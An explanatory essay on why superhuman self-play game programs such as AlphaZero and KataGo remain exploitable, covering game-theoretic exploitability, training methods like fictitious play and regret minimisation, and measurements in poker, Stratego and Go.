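# Unexploitable play as the aim of self-play, and why superhuman game programs miss it

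## What is unexploitable play, and was it ever the aim of self-play?

In self-play, a game program learns by playing against current or past copies of itself. It needs only the rules, not expert games or strategic advice. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go this way and reached a superhuman level in each within 24 hours. KataGo, a free Go program trained in much the same way, later became the strongest available to the public. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat KataGo but lose to most human amateurs.

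Game theory makes such defeats look stranger, because in a game like Go there is a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average, and idealised forms of self-play converge to it. But the programs missed their target only if someone was aiming for unexploitable play, and it isn't obvious who was.

### Best responses and exploitability

Here, a zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Go is zero-sum if a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in every position. It can be random, as a sensible policy for rock-paper-scissors has to be, or pure, which means it always chooses the same move in the same position.

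The best response to a policy π is the policy σ that maximizes u(σ, π), the average payoff to a player who uses σ against an opponent who uses π. It is tailored to that one fixed opponent and may do poorly against any other.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that zero-sum games have a value, v. One player has a policy that secures at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a policy that concedes no more than v. His proof covered games in which each side makes a single choice. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the result also holds for games of many moves that are sure to end, including chess and Go. A player who has found an optimal policy could therefore publish it in advance, though not the coin tosses that pick the individual moves, and still secure v.

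A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, each equilibrium policy guarantees at least the game value against any opponent, including one who has studied it for years. In other games, an equilibrium guarantees much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of Murphy's examples, the only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would.

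Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. Wang and colleagues define it as the amount by which a best response does better than the game value:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here v is the value for the side that the best response plays. Exploitability can't be negative, because an opponent can always secure v by playing perfectly. If it is zero, the policy is unexploitable. Murphy's formula applies the same idea to a pair of policies, averaging the two players' exploitabilities. Because exploitability is defined by a maximum over all opponents, if any particular opponent scores more than v, the excess is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

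### Strong on average, unsafe at worst

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the game value is 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3.

Now suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins against rock (half of all rounds), loses to scissors (a quarter) and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would gain nothing against this player, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. So always playing paper is the best response, and the player's policy has an exploitability of 0.25.

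The uniform player has an exploitability of zero, but it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock: it wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third. A player who always chose paper would win a point every round against that opponent, but would be completely predictable and lose a point every round to anyone who switched to scissors.

The ranking of the two players can also reverse, depending on their opponents. Suppose a league has ten other members, of whom eight always play scissors and two always play paper. The rock-heavy player gains 0.25 a round against the eight and loses 0.25 a round against the two, an average gain of 0.15. The uniform player averages zero. An accurate league table would therefore place the exploitable player above the unexploitable one.

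A policy's average strength depends on which opponents it plays, whereas its worst-case safety depends only on how it does against the single most damaging opponent, which it may never have faced. When people call a Go program superhuman, they mean that it is strong on average against a field of humans and other programs. A high rating does not put an upper bound on how exploitable the program is.

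### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and takes its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, normally cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group without eyes can still be safe if it has more liberties than the enemy stones around it and can capture them first. The ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would repeat the previous position.

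A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points surrounded only by its stones. White also receives komi, a fixed compensation for moving second, which usually includes half a point to prevent draws.

Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning that the opponent could capture them if play went on, and remove them. Computer Go mostly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the final board as it stands. Under these rules, a hopeless black stone in White's corner stops the empty points around it from counting for White unless White captures it. Wang and colleagues used a variant that removes such stones only where an algorithm can show that the surrounding groups are safe even if their owner passes for the rest of the game. A program that passes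 too early can therefore lose a game that a human referee would have awarded to it.

### Why one colour can always win

In Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, players take turns and both see the whole board. With the half-point komi and a rule against endless repetition, one of the two colours therefore has a pure policy that wins every game.

The argument works backwards from the end of the game. Every finished board is won for either Black or White, because the half point in the komi rules out a draw. One move from the end, a position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a board won for that player, and lost otherwise. The same rule applies to positions one move earlier, and so on back to the empty board, as long as the record of past boards counts as part of the position, since the repetition rule depends on it. The empty board is therefore won for one of the two players,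 who can force a win without randomizing by always moving to a position that is won for that player.

Murphy calls the general method dynamic programming and says it can be slow. It would be extremely slow for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions according to Wang and colleagues. The argument also does not establish which colour wins, or how.

The colour that loses under perfect play has a game value of −1, the lowest possible score, so every policy for that colour is unexploitable, however bad. For the other colour, exploitability is nearly all or nothing. If a program always makes the same move in the same position and even one sequence of moves beats it, a best response plays that sequence and wins every game. The opponent then scores +1 instead of the −1 it would get against perfect play, so the program's exploitability is 2, the largest possible. (Murphy's average over both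 colours gives 1.) Additional losing sequences would not raise its exploitability. Randomness in a real program's choices lowers it, but not by much if the weakness appears across many lines of play.

There was never much doubt that Go programs are exploitable in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that optimal play is out of reach in so complex a game, and that a victim must have weak spots. They wanted to know how hard those weak spots are to find. They tracked the computation their attack needed as well as its win rate, because anyone can beat a program by training a stronger one for longer.

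Go also lacks the trade-off that the uniform player faces in rock-paper-scissors. A perfect player with the winning colour beats every opponent, so no riskier policy would score better against any mix of opponents. Someone trying to make a Go program as strong as possible could therefore reasonably believe that it would also become harder to exploit. Strength and unexploitability coincide in perfect play, at least for the winning colour, but it doesn't follow that they stay close in imperfect programs.

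### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop with four parts: a neural network, a search, a finished game and a correction to the network.

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move. The value head estimates how the game will end, as a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At the start of training, both outputs are random.

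Before each move the program runs a tree search, which uses the network to look ahead. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, roughly one new position at a time. To reach a new position it walks down the existing tree, and at each step it takes the move c with the highest score. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, lightly simplified, the score is

average value of c + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

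where p(c) is the policy head's probability for the move, n(c) is the number of positions the search has already examined behind it, N is the total for all the moves available at that point, and α is a constant. At the opponent's turns the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. A move gets attention if it has gone well so far, if the policy head rates it as likely, or if the search has neglected it. On reaching a new position the search obtains an estimate from the value head and updates the averages along the path.

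A program's visit count, or its visits, is the number of positions it examines before a move. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training. After the search, the program chooses each candidate move with probability proportional to the visits that move received. More visits generally mean stronger play. A program without search takes its move straight from the policy head.

AlphaZero's search treats worst cases differently from older chess programs. Those programs used minimax, which assumes the opponent's best reply at every turn, so a single refutation is enough to reject a whole line. AlphaZero instead averages over the positions in a branch. Silver and colleagues give the good reason that averaging tends to cancel the neural network's errors, whereas minimax carries the biggest error to the top of the tree. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, recalls that older programs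 used minimax because deep attacks may hide behind harmless-looking moves, some of which a sampling search skips by design.

When the game ends, the rules supply a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

in which v now stands for the value head's estimate and π for the search's distribution of visits. The (z − v)² term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The middle term pulls the policy head's probabilities p towards the moves that the search preferred, so that the network learns to guess at once what the search took 800 walks to work out. The remaining term keeps the parameters small.

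The corrected network then plays the next games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the store of games as a queue in which new games replace old ones, and training draws positions from the games then in the queue. For Go, Silver and colleagues corrected the network 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time, from a total of 21 million games. They also added random noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search so that the program would try moves it would otherwise ignore.

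KataGo follows the same loop but adds outputs that speed up learning, such as a prediction of which player will own each point at the end of the game.

### Whose aim was it?

"The aim of self-play" can mean what each training step optimises, where the process would settle if it ran forever, or what the designers wanted. These can easily differ.

The loss above compares predictions with game results and with the output of a search. It doesn't include the maximum over opponents that defines exploitability. The value head minimizes its part of the loss by predicting the average result from a position when the current program plays both sides. Suppose White has a winning reply somewhere that the program never finds when it plays White. Black does well in games from that position, and the value head predicts this accurately, so the loss is small even though a best response would win from there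 every time. The search and the added noise give the program some chance of finding the reply, but that chance depends on the policy head giving the reply enough probability for the search to consider it.

An idealised form of self-play can end in unexploitable play even though no single step aims at it. A program with a separate table entry for every position in Go and a search that tries every move would stop changing only when no move in any position improved on the one it already made, and it would then play perfectly. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. AlphaZero and KataGo are not idealised versions, and their training stopped long before they had nothing left to learn.

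The designers' stated goal was strong play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues open *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, with the goal of an algorithm that learns "superhuman proficiency in challenging domains". Plaat asks in a textbook which methods play better than the strongest humans. The AlphaZero paper measures success by Elo ratings (a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results) and by matches of 100 games.

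In that paper's Go match, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, losing 19 games with one colour and 21 with the other. A perfect player would have lost no games with one of the colours. The published results therefore already proved that AlphaZero was exploitable in the strict sense, though they reasonably counted as a success.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the researchers who later attacked KataGo, states that nobody explicitly designed Go programs for robustness. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR AI, likewise says that KataGo was not explicitly designed to resist adversarial attacks. On this view, the defeats don't show that the programs failed at something they were designed to do.

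That goes a bit too far, I think the record shows, because the designers did care about holes.

 

AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made persistent errors in judging some positions, which led it into mistakes. Its lead researcher, David Silver, called these errors delusions. In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver recalls that the team collected 100 such positions and that AlphaZero, once trained, judged every one correctly without special training. He attributes this to the ability of trial-and-error learning to find the gaps in its own knowledge, and says designers should trust it to do so. In another interview, reported by Doggers in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, he makes the broader claim that self-correction leads from random play to the highest level of knowledge a domain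 allows.

So the designers of AlphaZero wanted a program without errors and expected more self-play to produce one. That is close to wanting unexploitable play, but their evidence did not measure exploitability. The 100 positions covered only known weaknesses. Exploitability depends on the worst weakness, whether or not anyone has found it, so a perfect score on those positions puts no limit on it.

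Liu and Wang (2026) do name the equilibrium as their aim. Their paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, presents QZero, a Go program from the Chinese company NetEase that learns by self-play without search. They write that its "only goal during training is to learn a Nash equilibrium policy".

The training step in QZero is again a squared error. The network estimates Q(s, a), the outcome of making move a in position s, and each correction pulls that estimate towards the reward minus the value of the next position for the opponent. A temperature α controls how much randomness the policy keeps. As α shrinks to zero, the opponent's value becomes the value of the opponent's best move, and the equation becomes the backward labelling argument from the empty board, with numbers instead of labels. A network that satisfied this equation in every position would play perfectly.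 In that sense Liu and Wang have good grounds for their sentence, because they chose the equation for the point where its updates settle.

QZero did not reach equilibrium. Liu and Wang had planned to lower the temperature, α, as the policy approached equilibrium, but after five months on seven graphics processors training was still far from convergence, so they left α at 0.081. The network's estimates were still changing, which is probably a bigger problem than the remaining randomness. A win or loss is worth at least five points in their reward, so at that temperature the policy rarely picks a move the network rates as losing.

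The reward includes a bonus for the margin of victory, to make the program play for every point. A half-point win is worth about 5.4 and a 100-point win about 9. This is harmless for a perfect player, because whoever can guarantee the largest margin can also guarantee the win, but it can reward an imperfect player for gambling. A line that wins by 100 points four times in five and otherwise loses by half a point averages about 6.1, more than the 5.4 for a certain half-point win.

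Liu and Wang tested QZero against its own earlier versions, where its results kept improving, and against people on an online Go server, where it settled at the amateur rank of 5 dan. Both tests measure average strength against a particular set of opponents. Measuring exploitability would require an opponent trained specifically to beat QZero, and they report no games against one.

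## When does self-play reach unexploitable play?

Liu and Wang chose QZero's update rule because it settles at an equilibrium. Whether self-play gets near an equilibrium depends on which opponents each new version learns to beat, and on whether the result is taken to be the last version or a mixture of all of them. Even rock-paper-scissors shows why both matter.

### Answering the latest version, or all of them

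Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns the best response to the previous version. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again, and the cycle repeats forever. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round, so a training log would look like steady progress. But every version is as exploitable as a policy can be, because its successor beats it in every round.

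In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each new version learns the best response to the average of all earlier versions. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

The first version again plays rock, and the second plays paper. Against an average of one rock and one paper, paper still does best, gaining 0.5 a round while scissors breaks even, so the third version also plays paper. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. This run breaks ties in favor of the move already in use, so the fourth version plays paper too. Scissors now beats three quarters of the history and loses to one quarter, a gain of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 a round. The average after four versions is therefore twice as exploitable as the rock-heavy player of the previous section. The next six versions play scissors,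 after which rock does better. Each row below gives the state of play just before the player switches to a new move.

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response to the average | Its gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | scissors | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | scissors | 0.16 |

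The last column shows the exploitability of the average. Its peaks shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of versions, though it can rise from one version to the next, as it does from 0.22 after nine versions to 0.30 after ten. Even in rock-paper-scissors, it takes about 6,600 versions to get below 0.01.

The newest version never improves, however good the average becomes, because it always plays one particular move, and an opponent who knows which move can take a point every round. The unexploitable policy exists only as a mixture of versions. To use it, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, a player draws one of the earlier versions at random before each game and lets it play to the end. DeepMind instead used a single trained network for AlphaZero's matches, so a theorem about the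 average would not have applied to the program that played.

### Learning from regret

Fictitious play needs a complete best response at every step, and in a large game, finding each one takes a separate training run. Counterfactual regret minimisation, introduced in 2007, avoids this by keeping running totals of regret. A player's regret for a move is how much more the player would have scored by making that move in every past round, with the opponent's moves unchanged.

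Suppose a player has chosen scissors ten times, while the opponent chose rock five times, scissors three times and paper twice. The player has scored 2 − 5 = −3. Paper every time would have scored 5 − 3 = 2, and rock every time 3 − 2 = 1, so the player's regret, the score missed by not always playing a given move, is 5 for paper and 4 for rock. Regret matching chooses the next move in proportion to the positive regrets, so it plays paper with probability 5/9 and rock with probability 4/9. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) recalls that such rules often keep the total regret after T rounds below a constant times √T, in which case the regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

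A little algebra connects this to equilibrium. When two such learners play each other and their regrets per round are added, their actual scores cancel because one side's gain is the other's loss. This leaves the most that any fixed policy would have won per round against the first learner's average policy, plus the most that any fixed policy would have won against the second's. The game value cancels in the same way, so the total equals the sum of the two average policies' exploitabilities. If regret per round goes to zero, so does the exploitability of both average policies.

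In a game of many moves, the method keeps a record of regrets for every information set, meaning everything a player can know at a given moment (in poker, the player's own cards and the betting so far). It weights each result by the chance that the deck and the opponent would have produced that situation if the player had tried to reach it, which is why the regrets are called "counterfactual". Low regret in every information set implies low regret in the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues report that the method generally converges faster than fictitious play. But again it's the average strategy that converges, and the records have to fit in storage. According to Perolat and colleagues, the largest games anyone had handled this way had about 10^14 information sets.

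### Damping the updates

Newer methods try to make the current policy converge by taking smaller steps. Instead of jumping to the best response, each update maximises the expected score minus two penalties, one for moving away from the current policy and one for being too predictable. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the solution as

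new π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + β log π(a)) / (α + β)]

where Q(a) is the average score of move a against the current policy. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a large α pulls it towards choosing all moves equally often.

For the rock-heavy player described earlier, Q is 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, one update changes the probabilities from 50, 25 and 25 per cent to about 44, 33 and 23 per cent, and exploitability falls from 0.25 to about 0.2. Two more updates lower it to about 0.065. Jumping straight to the best response would have meant always playing paper, which has an exploitability of 1.

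The damping has to be strong enough. Ota and colleagues prove that in games where each side makes a single choice, the updates converge from any nearby starting point if α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the payoffs. In matching pennies, where each player shows one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match, the right-hand side is 1. In their simulations with β = 1, the policies converged when α was 0.5, which makes the left-hand side 1.25, but cycled when α was 0.3, which makes it 0.69.

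The penalties also change where learning settles, moving it to an equilibrium of a slightly different game in which randomness earns a bonus. DeepMind's method for Stratego, Regularised Nash Dynamics, corrects for this in stages. It penalises distance from a reference policy, lets learning settle, makes the settled policy the new reference and starts again. In matching pennies, where the equilibrium is for both players to show heads 50 per cent of the time, Perolat and colleagues started from a reference that showed heads 99.9 per cent of the time. The players settled at 89.6 and 26.3 per cent heads in the first stage, and later stages move closer to the equilibrium. For games in which each player makes a single choice, there is a proof that the sequence converges to the equilibrium.

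A comparable guarantee for games with many moves and hidden information is recent. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy to raise its expected score, reaches such a shifted equilibrium in self-play. "Best-iterate" means that some version of the policy during training comes close to the equilibrium, though not necessarily the last.

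All these methods approach low exploitability indirectly. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) reduce it directly in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*. Each update improves the policy against its worst-case opponent, and they proved that exploitability then tends to zero. The training step therefore includes the maximum over opponents that AlphaZero's loss leaves out. However, every update requires computing a new worst-case opponent, and Perolat and colleagues call even estimating one during training intractable in Stratego.

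### What the proofs assume

Most of these guarantees are for learners that store a separate entry for every situation and keep revisiting them all. They also require exact values, or errors that average out, and they describe what happens as training time grows without limit.

None of these conditions holds for a neural network playing Go. AlphaZero's 21 million training games, at a few hundred moves each, contained fewer than 10^10 of the roughly 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest. It uses one set of parameters for every position instead of a separate entry for each, so correcting its output for one position changes its output for others. Its values are estimates, which can stay wrong for positions that self-play never reaches.

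More computing time alone would not fix this. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs that regularised policy-gradient methods come within a chosen distance of equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. That is a good result for a small game, but Go has so many states that even time proportional to their number would be infeasible. They add that no general convergence theorem covers their own method once a neural network replaces the table, nor the standard method it builds on, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

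### Does perfect information settle the matter?

The textbook statement is that self-play provably converges in games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where neither side hides anything. This is true under the right conditions, and the proof is short.

Suppose each new version finds the best continuation against its predecessor from every position, including positions that neither would ever reach. The first version plays correctly wherever only one move remains. The second plays correctly with two moves left, because the first makes no mistake on the last move, and so on back to the empty board, as in the backward argument of the previous section. After as many versions as the longest game has moves, play is perfect. Answering only the latest opponent led to endless cycling in rock-paper-scissors, but here it works without averaging because a player who sees the opponent's move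 before replying has no need to randomise.

The condition about unreached positions matters most. Imagine a game in which Black can open with A or B, and White has a winning answer to each but learns only from the games it plays. While Black opens with A, White learns to answer A. Black then switches to B, and White learns to answer that. If White keeps its answers in a table, it still has its answer to A and can now beat both openings. If White is a neural network, the updates for B may spoil its answer to A, which no longer comes up in training. Black can then go back to A, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely, even though the game has perfect information and White has a forced win.

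AlphaZero's queue of recent games and the noise in its search make this kind of forgetting less likely, but they don't rule it out, and they do little for a position that has never come up. So the textbook statement is correct for a learner that visits every position and forgets nothing, but it isn't a guarantee about any Go program. Ota and colleagues prove a version of it for their damped updates in games of limited length. They also used the method to train networks on five board games, including 9-by-9 Go. Training was up to four times more efficient than with existing methods, but that is a finding about playing strength.

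### Where exploitability has an exact figure

The proofs don't apply to the programs people build, so researchers have to measure how exploitable those programs are. They can do this in games small enough for a computer to calculate the best response exactly.

The largest success is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta essentially solved it with the program Cepheus, which used a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the computation took more than 900 processor-years and that the finished strategy takes up 11 terabytes.

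Poker researchers measure losses in thousandths of a big blind (mBB) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who always folds loses one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other, an average of 750 mBB per hand. The exploitability of Cepheus is just under 1 mBB per hand, and "essentially" refers to that remainder. Cepheus had an entry for every situation and updated every entry many times, so it met the conditions of the proof about as well as a real computation can.

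Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five smaller games with hidden moves or dice. In phantom tic-tac-toe, for instance, players can't see each other's marks and discover an occupied square only by trying to use it. In the "abrupt" variants, a player whose attempt fails also loses the turn. Dark hex is a version of Hex in which players can't see each other's stones. Each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, whereas Leduc hold'em, the toy version of poker usually used to test deep learning methods, has 936.

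The software also includes classical methods that use tables. After 512 iterations on the four board games, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, they reached these exploitabilities:

| Game | Fictitious play | Counterfactual regret minimisation | The same, with early rounds discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex (3×3) | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt dark hex (3×3) | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
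| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

The first row stands out because 3×3 dark hex has a forced win. Rudolph and colleagues found a policy for the first player that wins every game without randomising, even though the opponent's stones are invisible. Even fictitious play finds such a policy quickly where one exists, but it circles slowly in the other three games. In Go, too, one colour can always win without randomising, so the main obstacle there is probably the number of positions rather than the need to randomise.

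Neural networks did far worse than the tabular methods. To check their code, Rudolph and colleagues trained a network for 10 million steps with magnetic mirror descent, a damped method much like the update above. Its approximate exploitability was 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex, hundreds of times the figures in the table's last column. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tabular methods work through the whole game at every iteration, while a network learns only from the positions it meets. But Go programs also learn only from the positions they meet, and Go is a vastly larger game.

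The main experiment compared seven deep learning methods over 7,000 training runs. General-purpose policy-gradient methods, with a large enough bonus for randomness, had the lowest exploitability. Methods that adapt fictitious play or regret minimisation to neural networks did not beat them, and neither did Regularised Nash Dynamics. A convergence proof for the idealised version of a method was therefore a poor predictor of how well its neural version would perform. The size of the bonus mattered a great deal. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who dismissed plain self-play in these games may have run it with too little randomness.

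This result warrants caution because four of the five games resemble one another, the runs were short, and Rudolph and colleagues already expected the result when they tuned the competing methods themselves. They published every run so that others could check. Fan and Farina have since achieved exact exploitability more than 15 per cent lower than that of tuned policy-gradient methods in three games of this type. Their method evaluates a move by averaging over everything the policy might do next, instead of relying on what it happened to do in one game. Exploitability in these games is falling, but networks still don't reach zero.

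### A lower bound for no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of chips, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160, so nobody can compute an exact best response. For years researchers ranked programs by playing them against each other, and the top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within 24 mBB per hand of one another.

Lisý and Bowling built a simple attacker to test such programs. It has access to the program's policy, and after each action it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. It then chooses the bet with the highest expected winnings, assuming that after the program's reply both sides will just check or call to the end. That assumption is crude, and a true best response would win more, so the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

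It won more than 3,180 mBB per hand from each of the four competition programs, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Act1, the least exploitable of the four, had lost to Slumbot in direct play, so the ranking by exploitability didn't match the ranking by results.

Most of the losses came from solving a simplified game that lumps similar hands together, then applying the solution to the real one. The programs were close to equilibrium in the simplified game. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. It was nearly unexploitable by an opponent with the same four options, against whom an exact best response won only 90 mBB per hand. An attacker that could use other bet sizes won 2,403. A neural network also learns to treat some positions alike, so it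 could have a similar weakness wherever it groups them badly.

The same tests show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. Restricted to the four actions, the attacker lost 536 mBB per hand to that last program, although a winning policy existed. Against one of the competition programs, it won 619 mBB per hand when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when it had to wait until the third round, although the program was equally exploitable both times.

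Researchers still commonly report head-to-head results. Fan and Farina tested their no-limit program over a million hands against a 2022 version of Slumbot and won 33 mBB per hand, with a margin of error of 19. As they say, this is a sign that the method scales to a large game, but it is weak evidence about exploitability. The 2016 Slumbot beat Act1 even though Slumbot itself was open to losses of about 4,000 mBB per hand.

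### What wins showed in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Each player has about 10^66 possible arrangements, far too many to store in a table. Perolat and colleagues used Regularised Nash Dynamics to train DeepNash to play the game. They write that its only goal in training is to learn a Nash equilibrium policy, and that it converges to an approximate equilibrium. Liu and Wang later described QZero's goal with the same phrase, "learning a Nash equilibrium policy".

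The DeepNash team measured how often the program won at Stratego, not how exploitable it was. It won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, an online games site, where it ranked third, and at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight other programs. Vincent de Boer, a former Stratego world champion, searched for holes more directly by helping the team find weaknesses in successive versions. The proof behind the method covers an idealised process in simple games, and DeepNash approximated that process with a network. When it played, it also filtered out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes, so the policy that played wasn't exactly the one that training produced.

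DeepNash's Gravon ranking doesn't show that it was hard to exploit, although DeepMind (2022) offered the ranking as a measure of this on its website. Programs that are hard to exploit do tend to win, as Rudolph and colleagues note, but exploitable programs can also win often, as the no-limit poker programs did. DeepNash's eight losses don't show that it was exploitable, either. Even an exact equilibrium policy has to gamble in Stratego and will lose some games, unlike a perfect Go player with the winning colour, who never loses.

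The Gravon players also had little reason to look for weaknesses. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the players didn't know they were facing a program, or that its strategy never changed, so a trick that worked once could work again. Most strong players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

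Sokota and colleagues designed a harder test for their own program, Ataraxos. They trained it for less than $8,000, and estimate that DeepNash cost at least $3 million. Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to him, spread 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, and paid him extra for every win and draw. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen. In Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, he lost a 50-game series to the network without search by 26 to 21, with three draws. He then lost a second series to the full program with search by 31 to 14, with five draws, although he already knew its style.

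This is much better evidence than a ranking, because a strong player was looking for weaknesses and had good reason to find them. It still sets no upper limit on exploitability. Twenty games are few compared with the millions a computer opponent could play to find a weakness, and a human expert tends to look where other humans have gone wrong. Another 2026 result has the same limitation. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program for an online strategy game led the public rankings for ten weeks and beat the two strongest humans by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18.

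An experiment with Ataraxos shows that a self-play program can choose moves that work against its own network's quirks but fail against other opponents. Before each move, the program tries out candidate moves in simulated games, with its network playing both sides. A penalty normally keeps the final choice close to what the network would have played without search. With the penalty, search raised the program's rating from 2095, the network's rating without search, to 2218. Without the penalty, search found moves that exploited the network's quirks, and the rating fell to 1733.

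## Why do strategies beat one another in circles, and does this stop at high skill?

A whole strategy can beat one opponent and fail against others, just as the search in Ataraxos can without its penalty. Sometimes the results form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is called intransitivity. In Go, the superhuman program KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, and the adversary beats KataGo.

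No ranking fits those three results, because each player would have to rank above the next, and the last above the first. Most sets of results fall between a perfect ranking and a perfect circle, and a short calculation shows where.

### Splitting results into ratings and circles

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any table of results is the sum of two tables, one in which each entry is the difference between two players' ratings and one in which each player's wins and losses cancel out.

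Let φ(a, b) be player a's average score against player b, from +1 if a always wins to −1 if a always loses. A player's rating f(a) is the average of its row in the table, with a 0 for the game against itself. The circular part is whatever the ratings leave over:

circular part of φ(a, b) = φ(a, b) − [f(a) − f(b)]

The leftovers in each row average zero. One player's win is another's loss, so the ratings of all the players average zero, and averaging f(a) − f(b) over every opponent b gives f(a). The original row has the same average, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero.

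Suppose the program always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary wins 95 games in 100 against the program, which gives the adversary an average score of 0.9 in that matchup. The program's rating is then (0 + 1 − 0.9)/3, or about 0.03, while the amateur's is 0 and the adversary's is about −0.03.

| Pairing | Result | Rating part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
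| Program against amateur | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Amateur against adversary | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Adversary against program | 0.90 | −0.07 | 0.97 |

The ratings are almost equal, so they explain almost none of the results. The squares of the rating part and the circular part add up to the squares of the results, and the circular part makes up 99.8 per cent of that total.

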